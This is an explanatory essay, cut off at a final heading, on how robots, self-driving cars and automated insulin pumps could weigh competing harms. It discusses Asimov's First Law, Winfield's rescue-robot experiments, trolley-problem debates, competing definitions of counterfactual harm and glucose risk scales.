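# How robots should weigh competing harms when no action avoids all harm

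## When every action open to a robot does some harm

Robots now work in operating theatres, on public roads, inside patients' bodies and in the homes of old people, where a mistake can injure someone. Most of the time, a designer can simply require such a robot to be safe. The robot cannot meet that requirement when every action open to it, including doing nothing, harms someone or puts someone at risk.

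Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, describe a surgeon deciding whether to attempt a risky operation to save a patient's limb. The operation would help the patient if it succeeded but could do harm if it failed, and without it the patient may lose the limb. They argue that a doctor may hand a task to a robot only if the robot will follow the doctor's own duties, so a robot that does part of the surgeon's work would face the same dilemma. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes a boy who runs after a ball into the path of a self-driving car. Braking alone will not stop the car in time, and swerving will make it hit a parked car with someone inside.

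A robot here is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically without step-by-step human control. This includes a self-driving car and an implanted device that delivers treatment on its own. Hutler and colleagues use a narrower definition that also requires a robot to be able to move around and talk to people, which would exclude the implant. An action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under a stated default action, such as no treatment or standard care. Severity is how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it, measured on a common scale so that a designer can compare a bruise with a broken hip.

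Risk is the possibility of harm, described by its probability and severity. Expected harm combines these into one number, the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which gives an expected harm of one death. Goodall notes that formal risk analysts often call that product "risk". Distinguishing risk from expected harm is useful because the reactor and an accident certain to kill exactly one person are very different risks with the same expected harm.

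### Asimov's First Law

The best-known rule about robots and harm comes from fiction. It is the first of the Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov drew up in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell and which first appeared in the short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt a person, and also forbids it to do nothing when a person is in danger. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself. In the original set, the First Law takes priority over both of the others, and the Second takes priority over the Third.

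People still invoke the First Law. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu put ethical dilemmas to four AI models (GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude), and their results indicate that the law may guide how current models decide, according to Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026).

The law consists of two prohibitions and does not rank one breach against another. This matters only when no action is safe for everyone. In Scheutz's car case, driving on injures the boy and swerving injures the person in the parked car, so the law forbids both. Scheutz shows how the same failure can occur in a robot's program. Suppose a robot must pick the best action that is not on a list of impermissible ones. If doing nothing would also be wrong, the designer adds "no action" to the list. When the list covers every option, the program returns no result, so the robot does nothing, even though that is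 on the list too. The designer could make the robot fall back on whichever action scores highest by its ordinary goals, but those goals may include energy use and leave out how badly anyone gets hurt.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as tests of an engineering design and finds that they already contain this problem. In the first robot story, the robot Robbie saves a girl, Gloria, from being run over by a tractor by snatching her up without slowing down, which knocks the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids both grabbing her and leaving her where she is. Robbie resolves the conflict by comparing the severity of the two harms, though the law includes no such comparison. Clarke also asks how a robot should weigh a high probability of a lesser harm to one person against a low probability of a worse harm to another, and finds the stories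 inconsistent on this point.

The First Law originally had no rules for weighing harms, and Asimov's later novels added some reasonable ones. Harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, larger numbers of people count for more, and a robot that faces an exact tie picks at random and sticks to its choice. For the hardest medical cases, Clarke, following Asimov, thought the practical answer was to keep robots out of the operating theatre. That is not much help now that robots are used in surgery.

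Medicine has an older rule, "first, do no harm", or the principle of nonmaleficence. It mainly covers harm that the doctor directly causes and leaves giving aid to a separate duty. Hutler and colleagues point out that Asimov's wording blurs the two. With the two kept apart, they take the principle to advise against the operation in the limb case, though a patient who would rather take the chance may disagree. Nobody can apply the rule strictly, since a ban on causing any harm would rule out the first incision of every operation. Hutler and colleagues read it as favouring whichever treatment is safest all things considered, which already involves weighing one harm against another.

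### A robot that ranks harms

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) enabled a small wheeled robot to rank harms by giving it a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each possible next action, predicts what will happen to everyone nearby, and scores the danger of each result from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

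Their illustration has a robot and a human both heading towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

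A robot that looked after only itself would stand still or turn left. Winfield and colleagues added a two-part rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the human. Here, going right scores 4 for danger to the human and the other three actions score 10, so the robot goes right and bumps into her. Asimov's First Law, taken literally, forbids the bump, but this rule permits it because 4 is less than 10. The rule always gives the robot an action to take because at least one action always has the lowest score.

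In the laboratory version, a second robot, H, stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half second the engine, which ran on a nearby laptop, simulated about 30 possible moves by the first robot, A, each ten seconds into the future. Because there were so many moves to score, a weighted sum of attractions and dangers replaced the four-row table. When A was alone in the arena, it steered round the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A cut across its path, and H's collision avoidance turned it away every time.

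Then the team added H2, a second stand-in for a human, and pointed both stand-ins at the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's account on Robohub, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014).

In those 14 failures, A had time to save one robot but dithered. The videos showed it starting towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other, and turning, which lost the seconds it needed to reach either. The engine began afresh every half second with no memory of A's last choice, so when the two dangers were equal, nothing kept A on course. A managed to save a robot only because of noise in the trials. The robots never started from exactly the same spots at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine flagged one danger slightly before the other, and A committed to one robot by chance. After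 that first rescue, A faced only the easier problem of the earlier trial, and sometimes had just enough time left to solve it.

Winfield and colleagues could easily have written a tie-breaking rule. Clarke had recommended one twenty years earlier, in which the robot recognises the deadlock and chooses arbitrarily. They deliberately left it out because they thought ethics, not engineering, should settle which person a robot saves. That seems too cautious for an exact tie, where any choice the robot sticks to is better than none and a coin toss favours nobody. Their caution makes more sense when the two people differ, say because one is a child or has a better chance of survival, since a coin toss is then one contestable answer among several.

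A robot can also have a tie-break that nobody chose. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the rule in a simulated grid of 25 squares and used a program to check every possible run. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person, but they did prove that a human in danger never fell if the robot had a safe path to them. The first human never fell and the second sometimes did, because the robot always opened with the same move, towards the corner nearest its goal, which tended to leave the hole between it and the second human. The proof showed that the program followed its rule, but could not show that the rule or the opening move was fair to the second human.

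### Incisions, roads and rescues

The robot at the hole had to choose between two parties. Many hard cases for robots do not involve such a choice, and an argument that is sound for one kind of case can fail in another.

A surgeon knows that an incision will injure the patient, but makes it because the same patient stands to benefit. The surgeon and patient have to decide whether that benefit is worth the injury, compared with not operating, and the patient has to agree to the surgery.

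On an ordinary drive nobody is certain to get hurt, but no speed or following distance removes all risk. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that this would be true even with perfect sensors and hardware that never failed. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist moves closer to oncoming traffic. The car continuously chooses how much risk to create and who bears it, mostly without incident.

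In a rescue like the one with H and H2, the robot has to weigh harm to one person against harm to another. The person it leaves behind gets nothing in return, so the reasoning that justifies an incision does not apply.

Real cases combine these types. The limb operation is certain to injure the patient and then exposes the same patient to a risk. If the surgical team is also the only one available for a second patient, the case also involves choosing whom to rescue.

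### The trolley problem

Writers on self-driving cars have mostly discussed such choices through a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In the version known as "switch", a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so. In "footbridge", the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Strictly, the trolley problem is the task of explaining this difference, and Nyholm (2023) uses the phrase that way in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Journalists usually use it for any case where a machine must choose whom to harm.

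Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, start from a case that looks just like a trolley case. A heavy truck veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can stay put, and the five will die, or swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids then add the uncertainty that a real car would face. It can only estimate the truck's speed and weight, and the truck driver might brake or steer back. The passengers' chances depend on their age and on whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian might step aside. The car therefore chooses between two ranges of possible outcomes rather than between one death and five, and Nyholm and Smids think this requires a different kind of moral reasoning. Many people who would condemn swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian might accept it if the chance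 of death were 1%. Nyholm and Smids also object that trolley cases show one person deciding on the spot and set aside questions of responsibility, whereas engineers, lawyers and others decide a car's behaviour in advance and have to answer for it.

Goodall agrees about certainty and adds that a car usually has options between the two extremes. A car in a tunnel can swerve part of the way to give the child a chance to get clear, which the thought experiment does not allow. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that such cases can easily arise. A trolley case needs a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose who gets hit. At low speed the car has that control, but hitting a wall will probably only injure the passenger, so the harms are no longer equal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car has probably lost the control it needs. Himmelreich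 presents this as a worry rather than a proof. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further, arguing from the physics of braking that an emergency stop is the best response in all such cases.

Himmelreich would rather look at how a car approaches a crosswalk where the view is poor. One driver's habits there make little difference overall, but a software setting applies to every car that runs it, at every crosswalk, so a small change in caution noticeably changes the total number of injuries.

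Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. Engineers learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, though no gas is ideal. Stylised cases isolate one moral factor by holding everything else fixed. If causing the least harm were all that mattered, a surgeon ought to kill one healthy patient to supply organs for five others. Hardly anyone accepts that, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise hold that an unrealistic case can still be useful, and that a critic has to name the difference between the case and real situations that blocks the inference.

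Uncertainty is the critics' best candidate for that difference. Keeling answers that a machine cannot compute an expected value until someone has decided what the outcomes are worth, and that trolley cases help with that decision. The 1% example fits this answer better than Nyholm and Smids suggest. Suppose killing the pedestrian counts as much as failing to prevent ten deaths. If swerving is certain to kill him, its expected harm is 10, against 5 for letting the five passengers die, so the car should not swerve. If the chance of killing him is 1%, the expected harm of swerving is only 0.1, so the car should swerve. The weight is the same in both cases, so the change in verdict alone does not call for a new kind of reasoning. Nyholm and Smids also raise the harder question of whether exposing someone to danger can wrong them even if no harm results. Trolley cases cannot help answer it because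 the harm in them always occurs.

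## What counts as harm, and compared with what

A robot that ranks its actions by harm has to tell an acceptable injury from an unacceptable one. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot, which may cut a patient open to reach an internal organ but must not nick an artery on the way. A robot that looked only for damaged tissue would treat both injuries alike.

Hutler and colleagues want designers to give robots a "harm ontology", a catalogue of the ways people can get hurt and the things that can hurt them. One member of the team is building it as a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and the network links each object's features to each person's weaknesses. The danger therefore depends on who is present. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes brief inconvenience, but a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away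 an old person's walking stick may cause a serious injury. The catalogue also covers financial, emotional and reputational harms. Elderly patients can become as attached to a robotic pet as to a live one, so a care robot could cause distress without touching anyone.

Such a catalogue can list a planned incision as part of the task and a cut artery as a harm, but it does not settle what to compare the patient's condition with. Suppose a patient would have died without surgery, the robot nicks an artery, and the patient survives after a slow recovery. The patient is much better off than with no operation, but worse off than if the same operation had been done properly.

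### The default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, as stated in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A surgical incision that leads to recovery therefore need not count as harm overall. The account is called "counterfactual" because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the action.

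Whether an action caused harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon who decides against using a robot might operate by hand, prescribe a drug or send the patient home, and the harm attributed to the robot depends on which of these it is compared with. Richens and colleagues therefore specify a default action for the comparison. For a new medicine, the natural default is a placebo. For a charge of negligence, the default is standard clinical practice, and compared with that, a nicked artery is a harm even if the operation saved the patient's life.

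A default also helps to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a man who considers giving a friend some golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so the bare account implies that keeping them was a harm, which sounds wrong. Yet a customer in the United States who leaves no tip does seem to harm the waiter, whose income depends on tips, while the same customer does no harm in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Cause and effect are the same in all these cases, and only the expectation differs. By the same reasoning, a care robot harms a patient if it stops bringing their medicine after a year of doing so, but a robot that was never given that job does not harm the patient by not bringing it.

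### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why a machine might need this kind of comparison. A certain disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of the remaining 40% die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 20 die under either treatment.

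| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that looked only at survival would have no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it dies of the disease and would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have survived without treatment.

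To measure harm, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's actual result with the same patient's result under the default, here no treatment. If the actual result is worse, the difference counts as harm; otherwise the harm is zero. The average harm across patients is the expected counterfactual harm, *h*. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, *h* is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit is calculated the same way from results that are better than the default, and is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is how much each treatment raises the survival rate above 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the improvement in the average result over the default, so a machine that maximises the average result will accept any extra harm in return for equal extra benefit.

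To make harm count for more, they subtract a penalty:

*V* = *U* − λ*h*

*U* is the utility of the result for the patient, *h* is the counterfactual harm, and λ (lambda) is the machine's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the machine ignores the difference between harming and failing to help. Each unit of harm needs 1 + λ units of benefit to offset it, so when λ is 1 it needs two. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above zero breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, which penalises a wide spread of outcomes even if the machine had no part in causing it.

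Richens and colleagues also tried the formula on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from pooled trial data, with giving no drug as the default. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 with λ at 100. Near the top of the range, slightly more symptom relief came with much more harm. Giving up 2% of the drug's effect cut the expected harm by 90%. An implanted pump that set its own doses would have to make this trade-off every day, and the penalty seems sensible in this case.

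A simpler way to get the same caution is to deduct points whenever a patient dies after treatment 2, but this works only while the treatments behave as they did in training. If treatment 1 began to kill patients and treatment 2 became harmless, the deduction would push the robot towards treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual result. Under fairly weak conditions, some change in how the actions work will make a machine that maximises such a score do needless harm, even if its designers retrain it. The proof assumes that harm means counterfactual harm, so anyone who rejects that definition need not accept the conclusion.

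### The car that hit the fence

Driving has no obvious baseline for judging harm, like the placebo in a drug trial. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert the driver, Bob, but he would be allowed ten seconds to take over, and the cars will collide in eight. It steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car and avoided injury.

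The car did not harm Bob if the default is to do nothing, but it did if the default is to alert him and he is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues set a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They score Bob's possible results as 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the car. With the default set at 1, steering into the fence harmed him, because it caused a result below the default when a better one was possible. They call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been even worse. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and that would have worked, the harm was strict.

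Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle their argument. The argument matters for compensation, but it doesn't justify hitting the stationary car instead of the fence, because hitting the fence is better for Bob on every definition of harm. However, how drivers fare when they get eight seconds' warning could change the car's behaviour.

Beckers and colleagues have another objection to the simple comparison. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even if the drone had not attacked, so under the counterfactual comparative account, the bombing did no harm, which is hard to accept. Beckers and colleagues instead count a death as harm if the action actually caused it, even if something else would have caused it a moment later.

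This changes the number of patients each treatment is counted as harming. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, find that treatment 2 harms all 20 of the patients it kills, not the 10 that Richens and colleagues counted. They also compare each treatment with every alternative, not only with no treatment. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, so they count 16 patients harmed by treatment 1, where Richens and colleagues counted none. Treatment 1 still harms fewer patients, so the doctor's choice stays the same.

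Their sharpest complaint is that if harm means doing worse than a default of no treatment, a hospital can avoid all harm by treating nobody. This is a fair objection to a robot that only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues' formula also counts survival. It scores withholding treatment at 0.5 and treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 2 scores higher whenever λ is below 3.

### Whether more people would die

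Suppose treatment 1 has run out and a designer has set λ at 4. Treatment 2 scores 0.4 and giving no treatment scores 0.5, so the robot leaves its patients untreated. Out of every 100 patients, 50 die, compared with the 20 who would have died under treatment 2.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) show in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that choosing treatments to limit counterfactual harm is mathematically the same as minimising deaths subject to extra constraints. Adding constraints can never lower the minimum number of deaths and will often raise it. So if policy-makers adopt the counterfactual approach, "in general, more people will die".

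The argument is sound. However, a designer cannot use the same λ for every decision, because its effect varies widely. A λ of 100 had a mild effect on the aripiprazole dose, but in a life-and-death decision it would rule out a drug that saved a hundred people for every one it killed.

A defender can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that nobody can tell these deaths apart. A patient either gets the treatment or does not, so no experiment shows what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. In a trial of treatment 2, 80% of treated patients would survive, compared with 50% of untreated ones. Those figures fit any level of counterfactual harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on whether the drug kills people who were going to die anyway or people who were going to live. The value of 0.1 assumes that whether the drug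 kills a patient is unrelated to whether that patient would have lived untreated. A trial of treatment 1 would produce the same survival figures, so we could tell the treatments apart only by knowing how the drugs work. A post-mortem might show that a drug killed someone, but not that they would have lived without it.

The *h* in the formula therefore depends on a model of cause and effect that trial results alone cannot confirm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision, and finds that observers can infer that expectation approximately from the system's behaviour. Inspectors could therefore estimate a machine's value for *h*, but this would not show whether the value was correct.

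Sarvet and Stensrud set out an alternative, interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. Experiments can measure this directly. Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach, but they think this one fits medical practice better. When trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Interventionist harm cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, so someone who is sure that a doctor should prefer treatment 1 will think it incomplete.

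### Three tuberculosis treatments

In the examples so far, every patient either lived or died. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that a new problem appears when there are more than two possible results and more than two treatments. In their hypothetical example, a patient has latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The options are no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The table lists the possible results from worst to best, with the share of patients who have each.

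| Result | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics cure half the patients who take them, which is better than any outcome without treatment, so at least half benefit compared with no treatment. Some of the others may benefit too, if they would have died untreated. The share who benefit is therefore between 1/2 and 2/3, and the rest do worse. If the aim is to harm as few people as possible, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment.

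Once strong antibiotics are the standard care, the hospital compares weak antibiotics with them. Again, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients are better off with the new treatment, so the hospital switches to weak antibiotics. Neither switch harmed more patients than it helped, but the hospital now uses a treatment that leaves between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

The circle arises because this way of counting ignores severity, so escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea. Interventionist harm avoids the circle by giving every result a value and comparing averages. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but someone still has to decide how bad each result is, and the ranking depends on those values. If the six results are worth 1 to 6 points, all three treatments average 3.5 and none is harmful. Sawant and Stensrud give one reasonable-looking scale (0, 3,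 4, 5, 9, 10) that ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another (0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10) that reverses the order.

The example is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues than its title suggests. Their *h* takes severity into account, and if the default stays fixed, it gives each treatment a single score, so the comparisons cannot form a circle. A circle can arise if the default changes, as it does in medicine, where each new drug is compared with the current standard. A robot that updated its default after every switch could go round the circle one step at a time.

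*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a more general answer by proving that preferences about harm are consistent if they cover everything that could have happened to the patient under every option. Preferences can run in a circle when someone compares the options two at a time and looks only at the results each one produces. A machine that scores all its options together, against the same full set of possibilities, will always rank them consistently, but its preference between two drugs may depend on a third. In an example from the paper, one option ranks above another when the third is poor and below it when the third is good.

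They also answer an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil that makes harm aversion look absurd. A player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns' results are independent, choosing the deadlier gun saves the player in 5 cases out of 42, when the safer gun would have killed. Choosing the safer gun saves the player in 6 cases out of 42, when the deadlier gun would have killed. But if a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the deadlier gun, those 6 cases count as 3, so harm aversion favors the deadlier gun.

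Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail hearing. Compared with release, demanding cash bail prevents a new arrest in 6 of 42 cases and causes a new arrest in 5 of them. A judge who thinks causing harm through coercion is worse than failing to prevent crime could reasonably choose release. Giving extra weight to the harm caused makes sense here because the state imposes bail on a person and release is a natural default, whereas neither gun is a default. This suggests that a robot should use a harm penalty when choosing between intervening and leaving someone alone, but not between two interventions of the same kind.

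### When the definition changes the decision

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, reply to Sarvet and Stensrud that comparing averages can miss real harm. Their example, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) discuss in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, is a treatment for a deadly disease. In a randomized experiment, the treatment cut deaths among men by 28 percentage points, so it helps on average. But combining the experiment with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment shows that 21% of men would die with it but live without it.

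Sarvet and Stensrud answer with a proof that averages always reveal harm in the same cases if the analyst uses the same data. The figures imply that 70% of the men would choose the treatment, and all of these would die without it. The other 30% would refuse it, and all of these would die if they took it. In this second group, the treatment raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, so the average shows the harm too. If everyone takes the treatment, 51% of the men die, compared with 30% if each man follows his own inclination. Using the extra data saves those lives, whichever definition of harm the analyst adopts, because both lead to the same policy.

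Mueller and Pearl also compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which nobody can observe but engineers use to calculate real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that mathematicians have often found ways to do without imaginary numbers. For a robot's designer, this part of the dispute is about description, and detecting that a treatment harms some people does not require taking a side in it.

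How much that harm should count is a separate question. Mueller and Pearl take "first, do no harm" to mean that harm should weigh more than benefit. According to Beckers and colleagues, this means treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. When λ is 0 and patients either live or die, the rule gives the same answer as comparing survival rates, because the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm equals the difference in survival rates. When λ is above 0, the answers can differ, and following the rule can lead to more deaths, as it did when treatment 1 ran out.

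Trial data often cannot settle such cases. Suppose doctors choosing between strong antibiotics and no treatment give harm one and a half times the weight of benefit. The share of patients harmed is somewhere between 1/3 and 1/2, and the right choice depends on where in that range it falls. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Koch and Imai about which ways of valuing harm an experiment can always evaluate. With only two options, every one of these leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility based on the action and its actual result. If a robot deciding whether to treat or wait is to use a harm penalty that leads to a different choice from any such utility, it therefore cannot rely on trials alone and also needs assumptions about who would have lived under the other option.

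The choice of default can change a decision just as much as λ can, and designers have more control over it. Suppose treatment 1 is the standard care at the hospital that has run out of it. If the robot measures harm against standard care, leaving a patient untreated now counts as harm. Of every 100 untreated patients, 30 die who would have lived on treatment 1. Of every 100 patients given treatment 2, it kills 16 who would have lived on treatment 1, if the two drugs' effects are independent. Treatment 2 now has a higher survival rate and lower harm than no treatment, so the robot gives it however high λ is.

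## Expected harm: multiplying probability by severity

Winfield's robot could give each move a single danger score because its simulation predicted a single result for each move. Outside the laboratory, an action usually has several possible results. The standard way to compare such actions is by their expected harm, which can be written as a formula:

*E*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *s*(*o*)

To calculate an action's expected harm, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose a care robot can help a patient out of bed, with a 2% chance of a fall that scores 50 for severity, or leave him there, which is certain to cause discomfort that scores 2. Helping him has an expected harm of 0.02 × 50 = 1, and leaving him has an expected harm of 1 × 2 = 2, so the robot should help.

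Counting benefits as negative harms turns the rule into expected utility theory, under which an agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes this as the standard approach to designing artificial agents. Engineers write an objective function that scores every outcome, then program or train the machine to maximize its expected score.

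The argument for minimizing expected harm has three premises, leaving aside who bears the harm, which the sum ignores. Every harm must fit on one scale, so that a harm scoring 10 is twice as bad as one scoring 5. The robot must know how probable each outcome is. And the spread of possible outcomes must not matter, so that a 1% chance of a harm scoring 100 is as bad as a certain harm scoring 1. If all three premises are true, the sum includes everything relevant about an action, and a robot that picked an action with a higher expected harm would risk extra harm for no reason.

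### Weighing low glucose against high

Automated insulin delivery is a good test of these premises because one device must weigh the same two harms every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system has a sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause stupor, unconsciousness and death. Too little causes hyperglycaemia, or high blood glucose, which damages blood vessels over years.

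Reducing one of these harms tends to increase the other. A landmark trial of the early 1990s found that intensive insulin treatment reduced long-term complications but could raise the risk of severe low blood sugar (Kovatchev, 2012, *Diabetes Technology*).

To weigh the two, a designer needs a severity score for every glucose reading. Doctors in the United States measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and usually aim for 70 to 180. Simple distance from a target is a poor guide to severity. A talk at the *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* in 2017 gave the example of a target of 100, where a high reading of 300 is four times as far away as a low reading of 50. Kovatchev's risk function corrects for this in two steps:

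*f*(*G*) = 1.509 × [(ln *G*)^1.084 − 5.381]

*r*(*G*) = 10 × *f*(*G*)²

*G* is the reading and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and squeezes the high end, and the constants put zero at 112.5 mg/dL, which Kovatchev treats as the safest reading for someone with diabetes. Squaring gives a positive result for both low and high readings, and makes extreme readings count much more than mild ones. For a reading of 50, the logarithm is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.50, and ten times the square of that is 22.5.

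| Reading (mg/dL) | *f* | Score *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 22.4 |

A blood glucose reading 62.5 mg/dL below the safest level scores the same as one 137.5 mg/dL above it. Kovatchev calls the score a risk, but an insulin pump that minimises its expected value uses it as a measure of severity.

Engineers have built the same asymmetry into dosing algorithms. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes one that began as a program that set doses according to the unequal risks of low and high glucose. The controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* has separate penalties for glucose below and above a target zone, and the penalty for high glucose depends partly on how much insulin is still active in the body.

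### One scale for every harm

Suppose a patient's glucose is too high. A cautious dose will certainly bring it down to 180. A full dose will probably bring it to 112.5, but might lower it to 50. On Kovatchev's scale, the expected score is 7.7 for the cautious dose and 22.5 times the probability of the low for the full dose. To minimize the expected score, the pump should therefore give the full dose whenever that probability is below 34%. Many patients would think it reckless to accept a one-in-three chance of a serious low to avoid a reading of 180.

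Using a different scale changes the answer greatly. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes the Magni risk function, which has the same form but different constants. It assigns 50 points to a reading of 50 mg/dL and only 16 to a reading of 250 mg/dL. With this function, the pump should give the full dose only if the probability of the low is below about 2%.

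Published scales differ even on which blood glucose reading is best. On the Magni scale, it works out to about 139 mg/dL. *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control* includes two more scales, one with its best value at 90 mg/dL and the other at about 120.

Any consistent way of choosing doses implies a rate of exchange between lows and highs, because the pump has to deliver some dose, even if it is zero. A critic can still object that the two harms do not belong on one scale, since a severe low can make someone lose consciousness tonight, while a high reading slightly raises the chance of heart disease decades from now. This objection is stronger against a particular set of numbers than against having a scale, and writing the rate down lets doctors and patients see and dispute it. A designer can also check how much the numbers matter. In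 this example, the two functions agree when the probability of the low is under 2% or over 34%, so the choice of scale matters only in between.

### Forecasting the effect of a dose

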